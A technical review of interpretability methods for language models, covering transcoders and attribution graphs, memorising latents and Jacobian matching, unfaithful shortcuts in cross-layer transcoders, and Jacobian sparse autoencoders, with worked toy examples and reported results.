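Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's predictions and keep the original attention layers. They call the result a replacement model. On a varied set of prompts, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, the replacement model disagreed with the original on half of them, so it can't explain every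 answer the original gives.

For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

- They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which are the weights with which each head draws on earlier positions. They hold these fixed, along with the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it.
- At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, as a constant.

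The output now exactly equals the original's because the added errors correct the transcoder's mistakes, so any transcoder, however bad, would pass this test.

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from latent s to latent t has the strength

a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s, and w adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. Freezing attention makes these routes linear, so the edges coming into a latent add up to the input of its threshold function. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The analyst can see what an error influenced but has no account of where it came from.

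A short prompt can produce millions of edges, which makes pruning necessary. The algorithm takes the absolute strengths of the edges into each node and scales them to sum to 1. Along a path it multiplies these shares: if one latent supplies 0.4 of another's input, and the second supplies 0.5 of the output's, the path counts for 0.2. Adding up all paths from a node gives its influence on the output. With the shares in a matrix A, the total over paths of every length is

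A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then prune the edges between them. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so people sort related latents into groups by hand. The researchers found no automatic method that could replace this step, and different analysts could group the same graph differently.

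### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have inferred Texas first, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activate a group labeled "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". The shorter route goes from Dallas to "say Austin" without passing through Texas.

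The researchers then tested the longer route in the original model by inhibiting one group at a time, setting its latents to a negative multiple of their usual value. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on the Texas group. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

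The researchers got more specific evidence by swapping one state for another. They identified a group of latents for California using a matching prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and activated the California group, the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have produced California's capital. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

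Some of the agreement in such experiments is automatic. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects within that range have to match the graph. Only the indirect effects after that layer and the model's final answer can differ from it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on the final answer, and they chose their labels and groups before running the interventions.

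### How much of the model a graph captures

The Dallas graph was a success, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the published account covers a small fraction of what the model did.

Ameisen and colleagues measure coverage as the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to input tokens rather than error nodes. In a graph for one sentence from a patent text, this share was 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The prompt was unlike most of the transcoder's training text, as attacks on a deployed model often are.

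The researchers also tested the graphs against interventions on the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each latent and measured the effect on later ones. The graph's ranking of influences correlated fairly well with the measured ranking (0.72). They then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but this similarity fell over the following layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test. A graph may therefore get a long chain of steps wrong even if it is reliable about neighbouring steps.

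### A replication on a known circuit

The greater-than task tests circuit tracing on a behaviour that researchers had already studied by other means. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small with 589,824 latents, an average of 79 of them active. The replacement model predicted 59% of tokens correctly. The researchers drew an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and examined its most influential latents on about 100 versions of the prompt.

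Many of those latents respond just before a large number in ordinary text, and they raise the scores of large numbers in this task. The method found them without the experiments that Hanna and colleagues had needed. It also found a latent that promotes multiples of five and another that promotes even endings after odd years. In other text, the second latent is most active between the halves of a contrasting pair, such as after "and" in "pros and cons".

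The latents only loosely matched the earlier circuit. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons whose effect follows the input year, lowering the scores of earlier years and raising those of later ones. The top latent for the answer "18" favours endings above 60 almost regardless of the input, so it promotes 62 even when the input year is 1790. Another affects the scores only when the input year is 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. One influential latent promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire could not explain the differences. Choosing latents from a single prompt may have included some irrelevant ones, and scoring each latent alone ignores how they combine. The substitute may also do the task differently from GPT-2.

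Such checks have become easier to run. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a library that generates attribution graphs for open models and a website for exploring the graphs.

### Latents that copy single neurons

Recent evidence shows that transcoders can end up mostly relearning the neurons they were meant to replace. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 public transcoders for latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron. In the later layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, such latents accounted for 58% of all latent activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

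The other latents were less stable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the latents that appeared in both. When they widened the dictionary to a million latents, only about 22,000 appeared in both. That is close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 counting positive and negative activations separately. About half of the shared latents were copies of neurons.

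They also compared Jacobians in one late layer of Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's was modest, at about 0.3. It came from the neuron copies, which reached the same figure alone, while all the other latents together reached 0.05.

This partly conflicts with Ameisen and colleagues, who found transcoders clearly better than neurons with the weak activations removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result, then trained one linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons still had higher reconstruction error than transcoders but preserved the model's predictions better. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour.

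Transcoder latents pick out some things that no single neuron does. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers selected the best latent and the best neuron and checked whether each one's strongest activation fell on the phrase. It did for 76% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. It is uncertain whether the model itself represents those phrases as units or whether the sparsity penalty created the latents that respond to them.

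### What the graphs leave out

A graph with frozen attention patterns can show what a head moved from one position to another but not why it attended there. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at a second "Aunt". An induction head attends to the word after the first "Aunt" and copies "Sally". Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for such a prompt links the first "Sally" to the answer but omits the matching of the two "Aunts" that led the head to attend there. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended traces the answer "B" to the label "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

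Attention is harder to break down because it depends on two positions at once. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one, so an explanation has to attribute the result to pairs of latents, and 100 latents at each position make 10,000 pairs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns through these interactions and adds the results to attribution graphs. The problem was still open in early 2026, when *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov et al., 2026) noted a lack of tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. Its method splits the space in which queries and keys are compared into a few interpretable parts.

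The graphs also omit inactive latents, although their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote declining to answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, an analyst has to know that the latents for declining would otherwise have been active. Comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" showed this, but the method requires knowing in advance what to compare.

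Feature splitting also causes problems in the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. Grouping latents by hand works around this for a single prompt, but makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

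## A transcoder that gives the right output by the wrong mechanism

An attribution graph describes the transcoder's computation, so it is misleading if the transcoder produces the layer's outputs by a different mechanism from the layer's own. This is hard to detect in a language model because nobody knows the layer's true mechanism. Olah therefore built a layer whose mechanism he knew exactly, and found that a transcoder trained on it could still learn the wrong mechanism. He presents the work as preliminary, but the example is small enough to check by hand.

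### A layer that computes absolute values

The layer takes a vector x and returns the absolute value of each coordinate. This requires two ReLU neurons per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

No coordinate affects any other. In the training data, each coordinate is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the layer's neurons almost exactly.

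Olah then made one input much more common than the rest by replacing the random vector with p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) in 5% of cases. The transcoder learned an extra latent that activates on p and outputs p. The encoder directions of the ordinary latents for the first three coordinates also rotated, so that those latents no longer activated on p. If they had stayed active, the total output on p would have been too large.

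A simplified version of the memorising latent has weight 1 on each of the first three coordinates and a threshold of 2:

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

It adds m to each of the first three outputs. On its own, it compares with the layer as follows:

| first three inputs | the layer's outputs | the memorising latent's outputs |
|--|--|--|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
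| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The latent gives exactly the right output at p but the wrong output at nearby points. It is inactive whenever any of the three inputs is 0, so it doesn't affect the transcoder's output on most of the sparse random data.

A latent like this would be correct if the model itself had memorised p, as language models probably do with some texts. But this layer processes p like any other input, and only the transcoder has memorised it.

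### Why the sparsity penalty favours memorising

Both mechanisms reconstruct p perfectly, but they differ in how much activity they use. The table counts active latents and also adds up their activations, each multiplied by the length of the latent's decoder direction:

| at p | active latents | total activation |
|--|--|--|
| one latent per coordinate | 3 | 3 |
| memorising latent | 1 | 1.73 |

The memorising latent incurs a smaller penalty by either measure, for much the same reason that an SAE absorbs "starts with S" into a latent for "short". If each active latent adds a penalty of λ and p makes up a fraction f of the data, memorising reduces the average penalty per input by 2λf. Memorising has no benefit if p is never repeated or if active latents aren't penalised. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined whether memorising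 latents formed, as this calculation predicts.

Ordinary training text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and legal notices, so the conditions for memorising are easy to meet. The reconstruction error would not reveal the memorisation, because the memorising latent is most accurate on the most common inputs.

### Comparing the Jacobians

The Jacobians do reveal it. At p, the layer's Jacobian for the first three coordinates is

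| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|--|--|--|--|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

and the memorising latent's is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|--|--|--|--|
| y₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lowering x₃ by 0.1 lowers only y₃ in the layer, but lowers all three outputs in the transcoder. An analyst reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer's first output depends on the second and third inputs.

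Olah proposes adding this difference to the training loss, a method he calls Jacobian matching. The extra term is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

Here six entries differ by 1, so the term equals 6. (Olah's term makes one Jacobian resemble another, whereas Farnik and colleagues' penalty makes a Jacobian sparse.)

For a layer of a language model, each matrix would have millions of entries, and computing them all at every training step would be far too expensive. Olah instead draws a random vector v and computes

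‖J_layer v − J_transcoder v‖²

Each product is the rate at which the output changes when the input moves in the direction v, and a program can compute it without building the matrix. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average over many draws approaches the full sum. In the example, if each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, two of the eight possible vectors, (1, 1, 1) and its negative, give 12, and the other six give 4. The average over all eight is 6, which equals the full sum.

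In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated, so the transcoder still did not copy the layer perfectly.

### How training can get around the Jacobian term

A latent's contribution to the Jacobian depends on its weights and on whether it is active, but not on how active it is. A latent barely above its threshold can therefore change the Jacobian a lot while adding almost nothing to an L1 penalty. Olah saw training produce such latents, with large weights and very negative biases.

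For example, a transcoder could combine the memorising latent with three others, ReLU(x₁ − 0.99), ReLU(x₂ − 0.99) and ReLU(x₃ − 0.99), each of which subtracts its activation from the two outputs that its input should not affect. At p, these three cancel the six wrong entries in the Jacobian, which then matches the layer's exactly. Each has an activation of 0.01 there, so the outputs fall only from 1 to 0.98. The total activation rises from 1.73 to 1.77, still far below the 3 that the true mechanism needs. At (1, 1, 0.5), however, the outputs are still close to 0.5 each.

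Training favours this mechanism only because L1 penalises weak activations so lightly. A penalty on the number of active latents would favour the true mechanism, which uses three, over the transcoder's, which uses four. Olah trained with a penalty that levels off as activations grow, like the one for Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, and reports that it helped significantly. He also suggests directly penalising each latent's contribution to the Jacobian. For an active latent, the size of this contribution is the length of its encoder direction times the length of its decoder direction, so calculating it takes little compute.

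Because of superposition, a transcoder's Jacobian should not match the layer's perfectly. Suppose one active feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features. Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one strong component for the active feature and nine weak ones for the other things those neurons help represent. The weak components are interference from sharing neurons, so a transcoder should not reproduce them. He gives no rule for how close the match should be, but existing transcoders are probably not close enough for this to be a problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski found only a modest similarity in a Gemma layer, and Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, found that agreement seemed to get worse as transcoders grew.

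### Faithfulness and simplicity

Olah divides the common criticisms of SAEs and transcoders into those about mechanistic faithfulness and those about simplicity, meaning whether the transcoder describes the mechanism in the cleanest way. For example, if a model represents a quantity such as the date along a smooth curve, a transcoder might approximate the curve with hundreds of separate latents. This description could be accurate but tedious to read.

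He regards both problems as serious but worries more about faithfulness, because a clumsy explanation can still teach an analyst something true. Many criticisms involve both problems. The absolute-value layer also shows that the two goals can conflict, since the memorising latent gives a shorter explanation of p than the true mechanism does.

### Matching the model one layer at a time

Such errors may stay small because a transcoder has only one nonlinear step to get from a layer's true input to its true output. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably force them to use the same algorithm. He thinks this greatly limits how far the transcoder's mechanism can diverge from the layer's, although his toy model shows that the two can still differ within one layer.

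Cross-layer transcoders also have to reproduce the output of every MLP layer, and Ameisen and colleagues hoped this would give similar protection. But a cross-layer latent writes to later layers as well as its own, so it can supply the result of a later step without using the steps in between.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show this in a network whose weights they set by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

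e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If only one pair differs, i is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latent. The first-layer latents worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the outputs of both layers at once. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second layer's transcoder read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

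The incentive is the same as in the absolute-value layer. For the input above, neurons e, g and i are active in the network, but a single latent, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), can replace all three. If someone sets g to 0 between the layers, i falls to 0 in the original network but stays at 1 in the lookup table, because the latent does not depend on g.

Olah's argument therefore gives much less assurance about cross-layer transcoders. The transcoder matched the network after every layer, as in his comparison with sorting, and still got the order of the steps wrong. The coverage measure that Ameisen and colleagues use would not detect this either, because there were no reconstruction errors to count. But a lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impractical for the far more varied inputs of a language model.

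### Skipped steps in language models

The penalty for cross-layer latents is low for such shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of all of a latent's decoder directions, which grows with the square root of their number. For the same activation, one latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers incurs a penalty of 3, while nine separate latents, each writing to one layer, incur a total penalty of 9. A top-k rule doesn't penalize the extra decoder directions.

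If this matters in practice, cross-layer transcoders should have more active latents in early layers than in later ones. Lange and colleagues trained one on GPT-2 small and found that the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained together on the same data, had similar numbers of active latents in every layer.

The pattern is less extreme in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B a shared budget of 360 active latents per token, and the split between layers was learned in training. The middle layers were hardest to reconstruct and received the most, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3 received 13.8 although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both figures to how little of the budget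 it takes to write to later layers. A version with a JumpReLU penalty peaked in the same layer, so the sparsity rule does not explain the difference from GPT-2.

An uneven budget does not prove that latents skip steps, because merging repeated latents into one, which is a purpose of cross-layer transcoders, also moves activity towards early layers. Another measurement by Lange and colleagues has the same problem. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top output came from cross-layer latents in the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders it built up steadily with depth. A latent that legitimately carries information through the whole model would produce the same result.

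Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of each latent's decoder went to later layers in two public cross-layer transcoders, and how closely the latent's encoder matched one of the model's own neurons in the same layer. Latents with more of their decoder in later layers tended to match neurons less closely, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across the layers they report. They consider this preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. It is not conclusive, because a feature that the model really computes over several layers might not resemble any single neuron either.

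In the most concrete case, Lange and colleagues used both methods to trace Gemma-2-2B's prediction of "sell" in a passage from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". With separate transcoders, the graph combined late latents for words about selling with late latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list latents also activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, so they were not specific to the licence. Steering with the verb-list latents changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

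The cross-layer graph contained no counterpart to these latents. Its path ran mostly from latents in the first two layers, many of which just identified a token, so the model appeared to have memorised the passage. An overseer who wanted to know whether a model had reasoned its way to an answer or recalled it would get opposite impressions from the two graphs. The steering results favour the account with the extra step, but the researchers concede that they don't know the true mechanism. The model may have memorised the text, in which case the extra step is an artefact of the separate transcoders.

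An experiment on the original model could help settle such cases. Blocking what one layer passes to the next should leave the behaviour intact if several layers add to the same feature independently, but should break it if a later layer depends on the earlier result. In the hand-built network the behaviour does break, because the second neuron has no other source of information.

Lange and colleagues also suggest two changes to training. One is to penalize a latent separately for each layer it writes to, so that nine decoder directions incur the same penalty as nine latents. The other is to let latents write only to the next few layers, which would reduce the compute needed for training but still allow shortcuts within that range. They had not tested either change.

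## Jacobian sparse autoencoders and the connections between latents

Transcoders can mislead an analyst because they replace the MLP layer with a trained substitute. A Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE) keeps the original layer and places one SAE before it and another after it, with a penalty on the derivatives that link their latents. The penalty is meant to leave few connections between the latents. Farnik and colleagues compare this aim to writing readable code, because a programmer can follow a function that takes five arguments but not one that takes 32,000.

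### The loss

Let a be the vector of input latents and b the vector of output latents. Three steps lead from one to the other:

- The input SAE's decoder turns a into x̂, an approximation of the layer's input.
- The MLP layer computes an output from x̂.
- The output SAE's encoder turns that output into b.

The Jacobian J of this whole path has one entry, Jᵢⱼ, for each output latent i and input latent j. The training loss is

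loss = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ / k²) · Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

MSE is mean squared error, y is the layer's true output, and ŷ is the output SAE's reconstruction of it. Both SAEs use the top-k rule, so the loss needs no penalty on activations. At most k² entries of J can be non-zero, and the last term is λ times their average size. If λ is zero, training produces two ordinary SAEs.

During training, the MLP layer receives the true x. Farnik and colleagues first fed it x̂, but this made the output SAE's training data shift whenever the input SAE changed, and early in training the data were meaningless.

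### Computing the derivatives

A typical batch has about 1,000 tokens, and each SAE may have 32,000 latents. The full Jacobian would then have 1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a trillion, at every training step.

The top-k rule makes the problem manageable. With k = 32, only the 1,024 entries per token that link active latents remain, a millionth of the original number. To make the other entries exactly zero, Farnik and colleagues apply the top-k rule to the input latents a second time, which leaves their values unchanged but sets the derivative for every inactive latent to zero. Because the Jacobian includes only links between active latents, it omits any input latent whose effect is to keep an output latent inactive.

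A short formula gives the remaining entries. If A and B are the layer's input and output weights, D is the input SAE's decoder and E is the output SAE's encoder, then

J = (E · B) · S · (A · D)

using only the rows of E and the columns of D that belong to active latents. S is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function at its current input. Each entry of J is therefore a sum over neurons. Suppose an input latent drives two neurons with strengths 2 and 1, and these neurons affect an output latent with strengths 0.5 and −0.8. If both slopes are 1, the entry is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. If the second neuron is inactive and its slope is 0, the entry is 1.

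On one graphics card, training a JSAE pair for the smallest Pythia model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would have taken 66 minutes, so the Jacobian term adds less than 10% to the training time.

### Results on the Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using 300 million tokens. The Jacobians had far fewer large entries than those between ordinary SAEs. Small values of λ made little difference to either SAE, while values above 1 clearly harmed the reconstructions. For Pythia-410m, a λ of about 0.5 made the Jacobian much sparser and only slightly worsened the model's text predictions. The best λ for Pythia-70m was about 1.

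As λ rose, almost all the damage occurred in the output SAE. The paper does not explain why, but the formula for J suggests a reason. It contains the input SAE's decoder directions, which training keeps at length one, and the output SAE's encoder rows, which can have any length. Halving an encoder row halves all the derivatives for that latent, but it also makes the latent's activation too weak. The output decoder's directions also have a fixed length, so they cannot lengthen to compensate.

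Jacobian SAEs had automated interpretability scores close to those of ordinary SAEs on every layer tested. These were fuzzing scores, so they are only weak evidence that the latents are meaningful.

Measuring the sparsity of J is harder than it sounds because its active entries are almost never exactly zero. Farnik and colleagues mostly count the entries above a threshold such as 0.01, but that count also falls if every entry shrinks by the same factor:

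| | four entries | above 0.01 | largest |
|--|--|--|--|
| original | 0.4, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 4 | 0.4 |
| everything divided by 4 | 0.1, 0.005, 0.005, 0.005 | 1 | 0.1 |
| small entries removed | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Only the last row is sparser in a useful sense. To tell the two cases apart on Pythia-70m, the researchers compared measures that depend on all the entries with measures that depend mainly on the largest few. The Jacobian became slightly smaller overall, but most of the change was a real increase in sparsity.

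### Trained and random models

Three of the four JSAE researchers had also worked with Heap on the study in which interpretability scores did not distinguish trained models from random ones. They ran a similar control here and found a clear difference. Jacobians were sparser in trained models than in models with re-initialised weights, even with ordinary SAEs, and adding the penalty increased sparsity more in the trained models. Farnik and colleagues conclude that sparse connections reflect something that models learn.

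However, this comparison uses the threshold count. A commenter on Farnik's 2025 post about the method, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, argued that if training only multiplied a layer's output by a small constant, every derivative would shrink and the count would show greater sparsity, even though the computation was the same. Stretching the model's activations along one direction would also change the result, the commenter added. Farnik agreed that the measurement was tricky and that more data on trained and random models would help. She suggested dividing the Jacobian by a measure dominated by its largest entries before counting. The check on Pythia-70m addresses whether the penalty merely shrinks the Jacobian, but not whether training the model does.

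### When a small derivative means no connection

Because the Jacobian is a local measure, Farnik and colleagues also studied larger changes. They varied one input latent at a time, held the others fixed and recorded the effect on one output latent. Of 10,000 resulting curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is flat up to a threshold and then jumps to a sloping line. The relationship between input and output latents was more linear with JSAEs than with ordinary SAEs.

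In 97.7% of 10 million input-output pairs of latents from Pythia-410m, subtracting 1 from the input latent changed the output latent by almost exactly the amount that the derivative predicted. The median activation of the input latents was 2.5.

Most of the exceptions were pairs with a derivative near zero and a large change, which are connections an analyst would wrongly leave out. With 1,024 pairs per token, 2.3% is about two dozen, and a readable circuit might not have many more connections than that. But the exceptions may partly come from the top-k rule, since in these cases the subtraction typically made the output latent jump down to zero. An output latent that barely makes the top 32 can drop out after a small disturbance from almost any input. Each output latent has 32 inputs, so a single borderline latent could account for all two dozen exceptions.

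Changing one latent at a time also cannot reveal redundancy. Suppose an output latent computes

b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂)

| a₁ | a₂ | b |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both inputs are 1, both derivatives are 0, and removing either input alone changes nothing. The derivatives and the subtraction test would therefore both indicate that neither input is connected to b, even though b depends only on these two inputs. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a sparse Jacobian does not guarantee a sparse computational graph, although a sparse graph always has a sparse Jacobian.

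### Cutting many connections at once

*SCALAR* provides a stricter test because it removes many connections at once. It trained JSAEs and ordinary top-k SAEs on each MLP layer of a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, which predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. Each SAE had 512 latents, so each layer had 262,144 possible connections. The score is the area under the curve of how far the model's predictions move as the weaker connections are removed, and lower is better.

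JSAEs scored 24.5% and 9.6% better than ordinary SAEs on the two middle layers. They scored 14% worse on the last layer and about seven times as high on the first, where all scores were very small. The paper gives an overall improvement of 8.5%, but its scores for the separate layers add up to an improvement of only about 1%. The researchers also picked the λ that gave each layer its best score on this benchmark, which favours JSAEs.

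They also compared each cut-down version with the model that has both SAEs inserted and all connections intact. This separates the effect of cutting from the SAEs' own reconstruction errors. In the third layer, the two comparisons move in opposite directions when the penalty is strong:

| λ (scaled differently from the loss above) | score against the original model | score against the model with SAEs |
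|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1.57 | 1.03 |
| 0.0033 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.0056 | 2.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.0100 | 4.03 | 0.10 |

A strong penalty therefore makes most connections safe to cut, but the SAEs describe a model that behaves less like the original. The last column can also be misleading, because a pair of SAEs would score very well on it if the output latents barely responded to the input. In the last layer, the penalty made both scores worse at every setting.

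The benchmark is stricter than the JSAE loss in another way, because it ranks connections by their strength over many inputs and keeps one fixed set. The loss only rewards having few connections on each token, and these can differ from token to token, so a JSAE could achieve a low loss and still score badly on the benchmark. Results from the tiny model may also not hold for larger ones.

*SCALAR* proposes another way to simplify connections, the Staircase SAE, in which each layer's SAE can reuse the latents of earlier layers. The analyst then doesn't have to link several versions of a latent that persists through the model. Between whole transformer blocks, Staircase SAEs scored 63% better than ordinary ones after dividing by the number of possible connections. But reuse greatly increases that number, and without the division they scored 29% worse.

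### Finding sparse structure or choosing it

JSAE training never changes the MLP layer's weights, so all the added sparsity comes from choosing different dictionaries. A small example shows how much that choice can do. Suppose two input latents are active and the layer computes

y₁ = a₁ + a₂

y₂ = a₁ − a₂

One possible output dictionary has a latent for y₁ and a latent for y₂. Another has latents along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are the directions in which a₁ and a₂ push the output. The Jacobians are

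| | a₁ | a₂ |
|--|--|--|
| latent for y₁ | 1 | 1 |
| latent for y₂ | 1 | −1 |

and

| | a₁ | a₂ |
|--|--|--|
| latent along (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| latent along (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |

If a₁ is 2 and a₂ is 1, both dictionaries reconstruct the output perfectly with two active latents. The absolute values of the Jacobian's entries add up to 4 for the first dictionary and 2.83 for the second, so the penalty is lower for the second. But a later layer that reads y₁ then has to combine both output latents. This moves the addition to the next connection without making the network as a whole simpler.

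Something similar can work for any layer that is close to linear, if each input latent has its own output latent pointing in the direction to which the layer sends it. Farnik and colleagues found that the map is mostly linear when one input latent varies at a time, so some of the sparsity they measured could arise this way. Their examples of strong connections fit this explanation. They show five pairs from the 32 with the largest average derivatives in Pythia-410m, and in four of them both latents respond to much the same thing: the start of a negative contraction such as "didn't", parts of German names, the prefix "non-", or food service. Such connections show that the layer passes a concept on, but reveal little about how it combines concepts. The strongest connections may also be the simplest, and weaker pairs could be more informative.

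The random-weights control is the best evidence against this explanation. A layer with random weights also maps each input latent to some direction, so if the choice of convenient dictionaries fully explained the sparsity, random models should allow similarly sparse Jacobians. Their Jacobians were less sparse, but a difference in the size of the derivatives could account for some of the gap. Repeating the comparison with a measure that ignores size would make the result much more convincing.

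*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used the Jacobians between layers to look for features that interact sparsely. Its method only rotated and rescaled each layer's activations and dropped unimportant directions, so it could never produce more features than dimensions. Interactions became sparser in a small image classifier. In two language models they remained relatively dense, and the features were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. JSAEs, which have up to 64 latents per dimension, may succeed because the models really use superposition, or because a larger dictionary offers more ways to make connections look sparse.

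An objective could guard against convenient dictionaries by accounting for which output directions the later layers use. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, measure this for a different purpose. They average the Jacobian from one layer to the model's final layer over many prompts, keep the directions with the largest effects, and train an SAE on those alone. When they kept 1,536 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B, their SAE did slightly better on a concept-detection benchmark when it could use very few latents, but not when it could use more. They did not penalise the connections between latents.

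### Where the method applies

A JSAE pair covers one MLP layer, so it cannot trace a circuit through a whole model. *SCALAR* explains why extending the method is difficult. A transformer usually normalises the residual vector before each MLP layer, which makes every coordinate depend on all the others and the Jacobian much harder to compute. *SCALAR* had to replace this step in its small model with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. Attention is harder still, because it also links token positions. For GPT-2 small with 1,024 tokens, the full Jacobian of an attention layer would take up 2.25 terabytes.

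The efficient formula also assumes the older MLP design used in GPT-2 and Pythia. Most recent language models use gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies two functions of the input. Farnik and colleagues expect the formula to be easy to adapt, but adapting it would not guarantee sparse connections. A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* cited evidence that transcoders do worse on gated models and suggested that JSAEs might have the same problem.

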